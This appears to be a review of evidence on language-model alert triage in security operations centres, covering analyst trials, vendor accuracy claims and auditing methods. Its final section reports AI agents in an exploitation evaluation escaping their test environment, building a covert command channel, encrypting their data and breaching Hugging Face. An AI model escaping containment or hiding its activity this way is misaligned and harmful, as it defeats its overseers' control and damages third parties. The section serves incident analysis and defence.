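No other study here follows attacks through detection, combination and triage in the same way, but two test triage on more realistic evidence. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) replayed patterns from 129 past incidents in real Amazon cloud accounts and had an agent investigate 794 cases. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks (3%) and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 false alarms (27%). Gemini 4, in the simple pipeline, passed on a smaller share of the false alarms (about 10%) but closed a larger share of the attack alerts (36%).

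Search tools alone probably don't explain the agent's lower miss rate, since Gemini 4 still missed nine of 39 attacks with those tools. The cases also differ, and Begimher and colleagues work for Amazon Web Services, whose agent they tested. Their test starts with a case that somebody has already decided to investigate, so it can't measure how many attacks are never investigated.

ALERT-BENCH, by Tsegai and colleagues, uses alerts from real detection software, but it counts the attack alerts a model closes rather than the attacks an analyst never learns about. Of its 225 attack alerts, 126 came from a search for hidden directories on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. The best approach for each kind of alert escalated at least half of them, so an analyst would have learned about both the search and the scan. Only two alerts concerned the intruder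 gaining administrator rights. A model that closed just those two would have missed less than 1% of the attack alerts, but the analyst would have received no alert about the most serious step.

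## Trials with human analysts

People who review a model's verdicts may catch some of the attacks the model misses, but how often they do seems to depend on the verdict. In the best trial so far, seeing an AI agent's verdicts made analysts much better at dismissing harmless emails, but they missed nearly half of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's verdict and check less *automation bias*.

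### Microsoft's trial of reported emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The task is easier to review than log analysis because each email came with a folder containing everything the analyst needed, such as its text, attachments and pictures of the linked pages.

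The trial randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails:

- The control group (52 people) got the emails in random order, with no AI.
- The aware group (56) got the emails that the agent had flagged first, and saw its verdict and a short explanation for every email.
- The blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

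The emails came from a set of 93 on which the agent had made no mistakes, so Bono added two errors to each queue. One malicious email was labeled "not malicious", with an explanation that would suit a harmless email of the same kind, and one harmless email was labeled "malicious". This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The aware group read in its instructions that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one.

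| Agent's verdict | Truth | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Not malicious | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

The agent's correct "not malicious" verdicts cut the analysts' false alarms from 35% to 14%, but its incorrect ones raised the share of missed attacks from 17% to 46%. Each analyst had one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared, and 26 of 56 people in the aware group missed it, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group.

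Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the "malicious" verdicts, because the aware group accepted the false ones only slightly more often than the control group made the same mistake unaided. But each person judged only one email of this kind, so the aware group's true error rate could be anywhere from 13 percentage points lower than the control group's to 24 points higher.

The aware group also spent 53% longer on malicious emails than on the others, about 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper gives these figures in seconds, but only minutes fit its totals of 50 to 57 minutes for the whole queue.) Some of the extra time may be unrelated to the verdicts, because the flagged emails always came first and people tend to be slow at the start of an unfamiliar task. The blind group saw the emails in the same order, so its times could have settled this, but the paper does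 not report them.

### Where the factor of 6.5 comes from

The trial's headline result is that assisted analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure for a different way of working from the one in the trial. Everyone in the trial judged all 25 emails, but the commercial product resolves the emails it considers harmless, and analysts see only the rest. The calculation compares these two rates:

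$$\text{control}=\frac{p\,R_c}{T_c}\qquad\qquad \text{assisted}=\frac{\pi\,R_a}{T_a}$$

Here $p$ is the share of reported emails that are malicious, $\pi$ is the agent's precision, $R$ is the share of malicious emails in their queue that analysts recognise, and $T$ is the average time per email. In the original set, $p$ was 0.12 and $\pi$ was 1. The ratio $\pi/p$ alone gives a factor of more than eight, and the longer time per email reduces it to 6.5. If 20% of reported emails are malicious and the agent's precision is 80%, the factor is 3.1. In both cases Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

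The gain was small on the queue that people actually worked through. Both groups found about 4.1 of the five malicious emails, the aware group in 50.5 minutes and the control group in 56.9 minutes. The aware group therefore found roughly 1.1 times as many per minute, but the difference in time could easily be due to chance.

The formula for malicious emails found per analyst minute does not include the agent's recall, so an agent that flagged one blatant phishing email and cleared 99 others would score very well.

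### Do analysts need to see what the agent clears?

Bono argues that having analysts review emails an AI agent has cleared takes a lot of time and catches few of the agent's mistakes, because analysts mostly agree with its "not malicious" verdicts even when these are wrong.

A team that hides the emails the agent clears will miss any malicious ones among them. Analysts recognised 88% of the malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged, so a team that sees only flagged emails would find $0.88\sigma$ of all malicious emails, where $\sigma$ is the agent's recall. The control group, which had no help, found 79%, so the agent needs a recall of about 90% for the team to match it. With perfect recall the team would find 88%, but with the 80% that Microsoft typically measures, it would find 70%.

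Bono infers from a statistically non-significant difference between 79% and 70% that the productivity gain doesn't reduce protection, but non-significance isn't evidence that the two rates are equal. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss was 4 points, and the published p-value of 0.497 implies a 95% range from about 16 points worse to 8 points better. That range is too wide to answer one of the paper's own research questions, which was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work.

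The following estimates apply the trial's average rates and times to 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, with an agent whose precision and recall are both 80%:

| | No agent | Flagged emails only | Flagged and cleared emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found (of 120) | 95 | 84 | 97 |
| Harmless emails called malicious | 310 | 13 | 130 |
| Analyst hours | 39 | 7 | 32 |

Reviewing the cleared emails takes about 25 more hours and finds 13 more attacks, or roughly one every two hours. Many teams would reasonably spend that time on other work, so Bono's recommendation may well be right for reported email. But following it saves time by accepting more missed attacks, so a team needs to know the agent's recall before deciding.

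A team could also give analysts some of the cleared emails without the agent's verdicts, which the argument assumes they must see. The control group, which didn't see the verdicts, caught 83% of the planted misses, while the aware group caught 54% of the same emails. Real misses may be harder to spot, because the planted ones were emails the agent had originally judged correctly. The sample has to be large to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 90%. Among 100 randomly chosen cleared emails, about 2.7 would be malicious at 80% recall and about 1.4 at 90%, a difference too small to separate from chance. With 500 emails, the numbers are about 14 and 7, which is enough to start telling the two apart.

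In log analysis, a model's false explanations matter as much as its false verdicts. In the trial, an analyst who opened a wrongly cleared email could also read a plausible explanation of why it was harmless. If an intruder's cover story leads a triage model to wrongly clear an attack, the model's explanation will repeat that story and may mislead the analyst reviewing the case in much the same way.

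### A field study with the same pattern

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied analysts who used an agent on real alerts in a university's SOC. The agent looked up the addresses and machines in an alert, drafted a report and gave a verdict. Six of the more experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets of their own choosing. The published counts show how the agent's verdict compared with the one each analyst filed:

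| Agent's verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%, so they did not simply accept its output. Some of their corrections drew on local knowledge. For example, fifteen of the "uncertain" tickets they closed as benign involved a type of network tunnel that students at the university often set up.

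Nobody overturned any of the 38 benign verdicts. They may all have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are false alarms and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study doesn't show whether each closure was correct or a mistake shared by the agent and the analysts.

The analysts caught one invented detail, a suspicious domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It looked like every other finding in the draft, and an analyst discovered it was invented by asking the agent where it had come from.

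### The Dropzone study

*Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) reports that analysts using Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation agent, were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate than those working manually. According to the alliance's press release (2025), Dropzone supported the project and is a corporate member, but had no influence on the content.

The researchers randomly assigned 148 people to use either Dropzone or ordinary tools. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) identifies the ordinary tools as Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. Everyone investigated the same two alerts, one about access to a cloud storage folder and one about failed logins. An answer counted as accurate if the analyst correctly decided whether the case needed further action.

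Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that analysts were 97% accurate with Dropzone and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the login alert. The headline gains of 29% and 22% are therefore percentage points. Virtualization Review reports 86% and 81% for the manual group, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's figures are probably right, because they match its headline gains.

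Even so, the study tested 148 people on only two alerts, so its results generalize better to other people than to other alerts. If Dropzone happened to investigate both alerts well, its users could have done well by following its findings, and the results wouldn't show whether they had checked them. The researchers don't report planting any errors in the findings, or say whether the 15% of Dropzone users who got the login alert wrong had followed its findings or ignored them.

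The two groups had similar confidence, 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. This does not show whether people over-relied on the AI, because an analyst can be as confident in a conclusion they accepted from the AI as in one they worked out themselves. Virtualization Review nevertheless takes the similarity as a sign that people did not over-rely on it.

The alliance also concludes that Dropzone protects against fatigue. The alliance scored each investigation against seven expected steps, and completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the manual group, compared with 16% in the Dropzone group. But the second alert was a different kind of case, so the drop may reflect its difficulty, and two alerts are much less work than a full shift.

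### Google's incident summaries

Kramer and colleagues tested a later stage of the work, in which analysts summarize a finished investigation. In the first part of the study, 15 Google analysts read the ticket for an incident and compared two summaries of it, one by a person and one by Gemini 1.5 Flash. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They noticed factual errors in 42% of the model's summaries and missing details in 35%, but mentioned errors in 4% of the human ones.

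Some of the errors would have misled a reader about what the attacker achieved. One summary implied that the malware had never run, when its first stage had run and only the second had failed. Another gave the incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Malware cases had the most missing details, 62%, but the prompt asked for two or three sentences without technical words, which would lead any writer to omit details.

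These analysts can find mistakes when they have the ticket open and their task is to judge the text. But nobody compiled a complete list of the errors, so the share they missed is unknown.

In the second part, analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and edited 75 of the model's drafts. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the summaries that Google's staff had written during the real incidents. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of cases and the staff's summaries in 11%.

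This result supports combining a model and a person, but it may overstate the model's contribution. The people who wrote the original summaries may have been in a hurry, and their summaries were shorter. A fairer comparison would have used the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch under the same conditions. The final reviewers also chose the better summary without counting the errors that remained after editing. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired editors may miss some errors, and suggest that a SOC regularly review a sample.

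One participant saw a different drawback. While writing the summary, this analyst checked that the investigation had answered its original questions and that the story made sense from start to finish. A team that automates the writing may lose that check without noticing.

### Remedies for automation bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work from their own field, and several of the positive results came from online workers with little reason to be careful. But Bono's participants were security analysts with money at stake, so a lack of motivation can't fully explain the bias.

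Analysts can record their own verdict before seeing the model's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, this kind of step reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three such steps failed to reduce it in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

People who judge a case themselves before seeing an AI's answer may still change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. Across 560 assessments, they went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias, but this is a share of all assessments, and the rate must be higher among those where the AI was wrong.

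Deciding first also requires analysts to investigate the alert themselves, which uses up most of the time the model was supposed to save. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective of these steps frustrating. Deciding first would make more sense for a sample of cleared alerts, or for the few alerts where a mistake would do serious harm. None of these studies tested it on security analysts.

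*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2025) tested an assistant that shows the evidence for and against each type of attack and leaves the decision to the user. Accuracy rose by 21% among 13 users, but none of them was a SOC analyst, and the assistant used conventional machine learning instead of a language model. The study compared accuracy with and without the assistant, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the verdict helped.

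*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four styles of AI explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 students, who used them to judge alerts. Participants were right 65% of the time when the AI showed only its confidence and 71% when it gave reasons in prose, though novices tended to trust the prose too much. Accuracy was 78% when the AI showed what would have changed its verdict and 82% when it showed a confidence bar with optional reasons. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks and describes the sample as small. Every explanation came with a recommendation, so the study did not test how participants would do without the AI's advice.

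In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues had ordinary software attach a screenshot of every page the agent consulted. The model handled only text, so it could not have invented the images. Analysts used the agent on about 1% of tickets in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four. The screenshots made the reports easier to check and more popular, but the study didn't measure whether analysts caught more errors.

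Showing analysts the evidence behind a verdict probably helps least when the model has cleared the alert. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. An analyst can confirm in seconds that the 02:19 login came from 203.0.113.44, but has to search the logs again to confirm that they contain nothing else suspicious. Bono's example of a "not malicious" explanation mostly lists things the agent had not found.

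Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that people in a simulated SOC accepted an AI system's advice more readily when it used assertive language. Early correct advice led some to accept later advice almost automatically, and early mistakes left others sceptical even after the system improved. Malamas and Koutras do not give the number of participants, and not all of them were analysts. They also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some could have encountered early mistakes.

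Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose linking the displayed confidence to the cost of each error. If a missed attack costs $C_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$, the analyst should escalate whenever the probability of an attack is at least

$$t^*=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If missing an attack is ten times as harmful as a needless escalation, the escalation threshold $t^*$ is 1/11, so an alert with a 10% chance of being an attack should be escalated even though "90% benign" sounds reassuring. The tests used fixed thresholds in place of analysts, so they show that the arithmetic works but not that people would follow it.

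Airports already insert known test cases into baggage screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that software adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray images because real weapons are rare, and that many countries require this. The aim is to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. Some of the pictures look unrealistic, which may make the practice less effective.

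A SOC could do the same by replaying alerts from a past intrusion with a false "benign" verdict attached. Bono's planted errors were tests of this kind, but they served only as a measurement. Whether regular tests would keep analysts alert is still unknown. They would at least give a team its own miss rate to compare with Bono's 46%, though the estimate would be rough. If analysts missed 23 of 50 planted attacks, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 60%.

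## Surveys and figures from working security teams

Most security teams don't measure their own miss rate, so few could compare it with the 46% in Bono's trial. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 25% of practitioners track recall for their AI tools, while 45% track savings in time and cost. Published evidence from working teams also lacks a reliable count of missed attacks. Surveys record people's experience with the tools, and operating figures record how fast cases close or how often somebody agreed with a verdict.

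### What practitioners report

The 2026 SANS AI Survey had 536 respondents, all IT and security professionals. Active use of AI for cybersecurity rose from 50% in 2025 to 78%, and the share reporting significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63%. The main shortcomings were false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident but wrong output.

More teams now use the tools, so the share reporting shortcomings could have risen from 45% to 63% without the tools getting worse. If both percentages cover all respondents and only active users reported shortcomings, the share among users fell from 90% to 81%. This is only one possible reading, because Bromiley doesn't print the question behind the 63% or say who answered it.

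Respondents also reported how often in the past 12 months an AI security tool had given guidance that led their team in the wrong direction. The answers were never (32%), one to five times (23%), six to 20 times (33%), and more than 20 times (9%). These answers can't be converted into an error rate because nobody counted how often the teams had asked for guidance. They also cover only the mistakes that people noticed. Analysts notice false alarms because they spend time investigating them, but a wrongly closed alert usually goes unnoticed, which may partly explain why false positives are so prominent among the complaints.

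When asked which decisions they would trust AI to make without a person, 49% of respondents chose classifying threats, 37% alert triage, and 30% confirming that a threat is real. The last two answers are hard to reconcile, because closing an alert requires judging whether the threat is real. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advises people to learn how a tool fails and to check its output "in proportion to what being wrong costs you".

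Every respondent to the survey worked for an organisation that was already using AI or planning to, so 78% probably overstates use among organisations in general. Only 10% of respondents were SOC analysts, and the questions covered all AI used for security, not just language models. The survey also has commercial ties, as Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells an AI investigation tool, and SANS lists 14 companies as sponsors, including Microsoft and Google. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a separate survey of 444 practitioners, found that 79% of SOCs used AI but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow.

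For its 2026 report, SOC-CMM, which publishes a model that SOCs use to assess their own maturity, surveyed about 200 SOCs on how much value they get from AI. About 10% reported excellent value, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) that promotes the security company Conifers. The article doesn't separate the teams that reported some value from those that reported none.

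These results look much worse than those in Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), where 97% of 500 security professionals reported positive outcomes. Rapid7, which sells security software, commissioned that survey. But the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a team that gets "some value" from AI has also had a positive outcome.

The Conifers article attributes the low scores to AI tools that each handle one stage of the work without sharing information, and says the most satisfied SOCs connect the stages. Conifers sells a product that does this, and the article gives no figures for the comparison. Only about 20 of the roughly 200 SOCs surveyed are in the "excellent" group.

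### Microsoft's operating data

Data from live operations do not depend on people's memories and impressions. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for analysts, with 88 similar ones that had not. The data covered 95,522 incidents. From the third month after adoption, the adopters resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group, but there was no clear difference in the first two months.

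The published standard error implies a range from almost nothing to about 51% around the 30% estimate. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, also warn that adopters may have hired more analysts or bought other software at the same time.

Resolution time is measured from when an analyst opens an incident to when somebody marks it as resolved, so it doesn't show whether the analyst made the right decision. An analyst who believes a wrong summary and closes a real intrusion in five minutes lowers the average. The main analysis also excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours, which probably include many of the most serious ones.

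Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, measured correctness more directly. Their agent re-examines incidents in Microsoft's Defender system for attacker activity that the original alerts missed:

1. It chooses relevant log tables, collects records about the accounts, machines and addresses in the incident, and combines repetitive ones into a timeline.
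2. It proposes explanations, including harmless ones, and looks for evidence for and against each. It does this twice, and the second round can follow up accounts or machines discovered in the first.
3. If it finds malicious activity that no existing alert covers, it issues a new alert with the supporting evidence.

The agent issued alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and marked 871 as correct, a precision of 80.1%. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about an attacker's first entry, where the evidence may be little more than an unusual login.

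Customers chose which alerts to grade, and they probably graded only a small share. The study doesn't give the total number of alerts, but 15% of the 90,000 investigations whose costs it reports would come to at least 13,500. The ungraded alerts could be better or worse than the graded ones, because customers may respond mainly to annoying false alarms or mainly to alerts that helped them. Some customers may also have accepted the agent's explanation without checking it.

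Customers can't grade an alert that the agent never issued, so these data don't measure recall. To estimate recall, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex attacks, hid all the alerts about one phase of each, and had the agent search the remaining logs. Using GPT-5.4, the agent found 66% of the hidden activity with 97% precision.

That precision is much higher than in live use, partly because every test incident was a real attack, so the agent had less harmless activity to misjudge. The live system also ran on the older GPT-4.1. Even the 66% may be optimistic for live work, because about ten other alerts remained visible in each test incident, giving the agent clues about where to look. The agent also never examines attacks that set off no alert.

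### Why a system that closes everything can be 99% accurate

Vendors often advertise a single accuracy figure, the share of all alerts that their system judged correctly. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts and 1% of them are about real attacks. One system closes everything. Another escalates 490 alerts to analysts:

| | Closes everything | Escalates 490 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated (of 100) | 0 | 90 |
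| Harmless alerts closed (of 9,900) | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 95.9% |

A system that closes every alert is useless, but it can have higher accuracy than a useful one, and its accuracy rises as real attacks become rarer. Intezer (2026), which sells an AI system for SOCs, found that about 0.02% of alerts about AI activity in its customers' companies were real attacks. A system that closed all of these alerts would be about 99.98% accurate.

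Intezer's best-known claim is 98% accuracy over more than 25 million alerts. According to The Hacker News (2026), the system passed fewer than 2% of the alerts to a person, so it handled at least 24.5 million on its own. At 98% accuracy, about 500,000 verdicts would still be wrong, and the number of missed attacks among them matters far more than the total.

Neither the article nor *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), the company's own summary, explains how Intezer established the correct answers. The most convincing evidence comes from 82,000 alerts for which Intezer examined the machine's live memory. It found 2,600 active infections, and the customer's endpoint protection software had already marked 51% of them as dealt with. A memory scan can contradict an earlier verdict with evidence that isn't in the alert, but these scans covered only about one alert in 300.

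The article also says that 1% of an average organisation's 450,000 yearly alerts is about 54 missed threats, but 1% would be 4,500. The 54 makes sense if it is 1% of confirmed incidents, since the article reports that nearly 1% of those began with a low-severity alert. The organisation would then have about 5,400 incidents a year, equal to 1.2% of its alerts. If each incident produced one alert, a system that closed every alert would be 98.8% accurate, slightly better than Intezer's 98%. The 98% is therefore not enough to tell whether Intezer's system is better than closing every alert.

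Separate figures for attacks and harmless alerts would be more useful, but only if they were clearly defined. *3 Critical Metrics for Evaluating AI SOC Solutions* (Tevet, 2025) gives Intezer's 2024 results as 93.45% for identifying real threats and 97.7% for dismissing harmless alerts. Intezer's *The SOC Magnificent Quadrant* gives what appear to be the same results but describes them as the accuracy of escalated alerts and of alerts that needed no action.

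Under Tevet's description, the system missed 6.55% of real threats. Under the other, 2.32% of the alerts it classified as harmless were not. Intezer resolved 68.4% of alerts without further action, so the second description means it would have wrongly closed about 159 of every 10,000 alerts. Some of those may have been minor problems rather than attacks, but the number of missed threats could be much larger than Tevet's description suggests.

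The 99.93% in Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) is ambiguous in the same way. "Benign alert accuracy" could mean the share of harmless alerts that the system labels benign, which would be 100% for a system that labels every alert benign. It could also mean the share of "benign" verdicts that are correct, which depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

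### Auditing closed alerts

Somebody has to reinvestigate some of the alerts a model has closed to find out how many were real attacks. CrowdStrike's own analysts review and score its agents' decisions, but reviewers who can see the verdict may agree with it too readily, as the analysts in Bono's trial did.

Comparing a model with analysts' past verdicts can also hide mistakes that the model and the analysts share. Elastic describes giving its agents the history of each detection rule, including how analysts closed earlier cases. A record that 48 of a rule's last 50 alerts were false positives is useful to an agent. But if analysts were wrong about one of the 48, an agent that repeats their mistake will be counted as correct.

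A sound audit starts by giving a random sample of closed alerts to analysts who don't know the model's verdicts. The analysts should search the original logs, not just the text that the model read.

The sample has to be large because attacks are rare among closed alerts. If a share $q$ of closed alerts are about attacks, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is about

$$(1-q)^n$$

The chance of finding no attacks in a random sample of $n$ closed alerts falls to 5% when the miss rate $q$, the share of closed alerts that were about attacks, is roughly $3/n$. In the example, the second system closed 9,510 alerts, including 10 about attacks. More than half of random samples of 500 would include none of those 10. A sample with no attacks would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or 57 missed attack alerts, so the system's recall could be as low as 61%. Ruling out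 a recall below 90% would take a sample of about 3,000 alerts with no attacks among them.

Few teams would have time for that. Respondents to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* put the average investigation at about 75 minutes, so 500 alerts would take 625 hours and 3,000 would take 3,750. A team can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where it expects mistakes. For example, it might recheck one in ten closures that relied on text an attacker could have written, and one in 100 of the others. It would then estimate the total by counting each miss in the first group as ten and each miss in the second as 100. The estimate is rough if the team finds only a few misses, and the team should publish the counts so that others can calculate the uncertainty.

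Test attacks make recall easier to measure because the team knows the correct answer in advance. Andesite's *How We Ensure* describes running attacks in a simulated company with its own users and security software. Testers could also attack the real network without warning the analysts, so that the test includes gaps in the logs and unusual local practices that a simulation may lack.

Both the number and the variety of test attacks matter. Microsoft's phishing agent caught all 11 malicious emails in Bono's original set, but an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails on average would catch all 11 about one time in 12. Canale's simulated pipeline did far worse on attack types that its rules had not been tuned for, so teams should report results for familiar and new types separately. They should also state whether the detectors, the model or the analysts missed each attack.

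Sampling and test attacks can both miss the methods that real intruders use, so teams should also trace every confirmed intrusion back to its first alert. Suppose the finance documents from `files01` appear for sale three weeks after the theft, and the team finds that the 212-megabyte transfer had raised an alert, which the model closed a minute later. The team should record which version of the model closed the alert, what evidence the model had read, and how long the intruder then went unnoticed. Over a year, the team could publish how many intrusions had an earlier alert, and how many of those alerts were closed by a model, a fixed rule or a person.

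In the SANS survey, 49% of practitioners use post-mortems of incidents to check their AI tools. This method finds only attacks that eventually came to light, so it gives a minimum count of the attacks the tools missed. It also works only if the team keeps the old logs and the model's input long enough.

Audits should count attacks as well as alerts, because a single cause can produce thousands of alerts. In Intezer's data on AI activity, 55% of the "critical" alerts for one detection came from a single customer, where a developer's coding agent was setting up its working environment. Misjudging that one activity would mean misclassifying more than half of those alerts.

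Finally, a model's miss rate means little unless it is compared with what the team would miss without the model. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, notes that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. A model that recognises 70% of the attacks among those alerts finds attacks that the team would otherwise have missed. But if a model with the same recall replaces analysts who were finding 90%, the team misses more attacks than before.

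## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: AI investigating an AI attacker

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used language models to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which later let outside researchers study their records. Hugging Face and the researchers therefore reconstructed the same attack from mostly different evidence, and both used models for most of the reading. Comparing their accounts partly makes up for the lack of a known correct account, which no real intrusion has.

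The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, then took over a machine a third party had left open to the internet. From there they uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal files and, later, run commands. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

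### An attack that the model noticed but underrated

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of several signals exposed the attack. But people responded late. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* both report that the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. ZenML adds that the system had misjudged their severity. noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, places the failure one step earlier, in a lack of correlation between the signals.

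Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This is consistent with a failure to page people during the attack, whose busiest day, 11 July, was a Saturday.

The agents carried on for nearly two days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but a test that scores only whether a model recognised an attack would still count this as a success. The case also can't show how many false alarms the same model raises in an ordinary week.

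People at OpenAI made a similar mistake with better information. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to port scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator rights on that server, so they took it offline and fixed the flaw. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents got out through a different flaw the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

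### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Most victims have only their own logs. Hugging Face also got some of the attackers' logs, because its staff retrieved them from the third-party machine while they were stopping the intrusion. The company explained its method on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary. The work had roughly these parts:

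1. The team took the logs from the third-party machine and matched the entries to the commands the agents had run and the answers they had submitted to the evaluation.
2. GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese lab Z.ai, worked out how the agents had encrypted their programs and data, and decoded most of them.
3. The team matched the agents' actions with the platform's own logs, mainly from the machines that process datasets and from the interface through which users send requests.
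4. It grouped about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters, or nearly three actions per cluster.
5. Analysis agents went through the whole action log to build a timeline, list signs of compromise that others could search for, map the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real effects from decoys.

GLM-5.2 also helped the team build an interface for browsing the actions. The daily counts that noze gives add up to 17,613, the exact total in the company's interactive replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*:

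| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping from the test environment and setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's systems and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

Hugging Face estimates that this work took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody repeated it by hand for comparison, but the estimate is easy to believe. At one minute per action, a single analyst would need about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

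The decoding is probably the most trustworthy part of the model's work because the result is easy to check. The agents had compressed their data, scrambled it with a secret key and split it into pieces. With the wrong key, the pieces don't decompress into anything readable. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the passwords, keys and other secrets that the team recovered from the same logs once it had the agents' key.

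The 25% figure compares the plain search with the better method, so it doesn't account for secrets that both missed. Hugging Face decoded only "most" of the agents' programs and data.

Deciding which actions had a real effect is much harder to check. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for this step and describes no manual check of the agents' conclusions, and the detailed summaries by noze and ZenML mention neither. Suppose that 1% of the 17,600 actions had a real effect, and that a model recognises 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 1,030 actions, of which 158 had a real effect, and miss 18, one of which could be the theft of a password that still works.

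### Conclusions that didn't depend on the model

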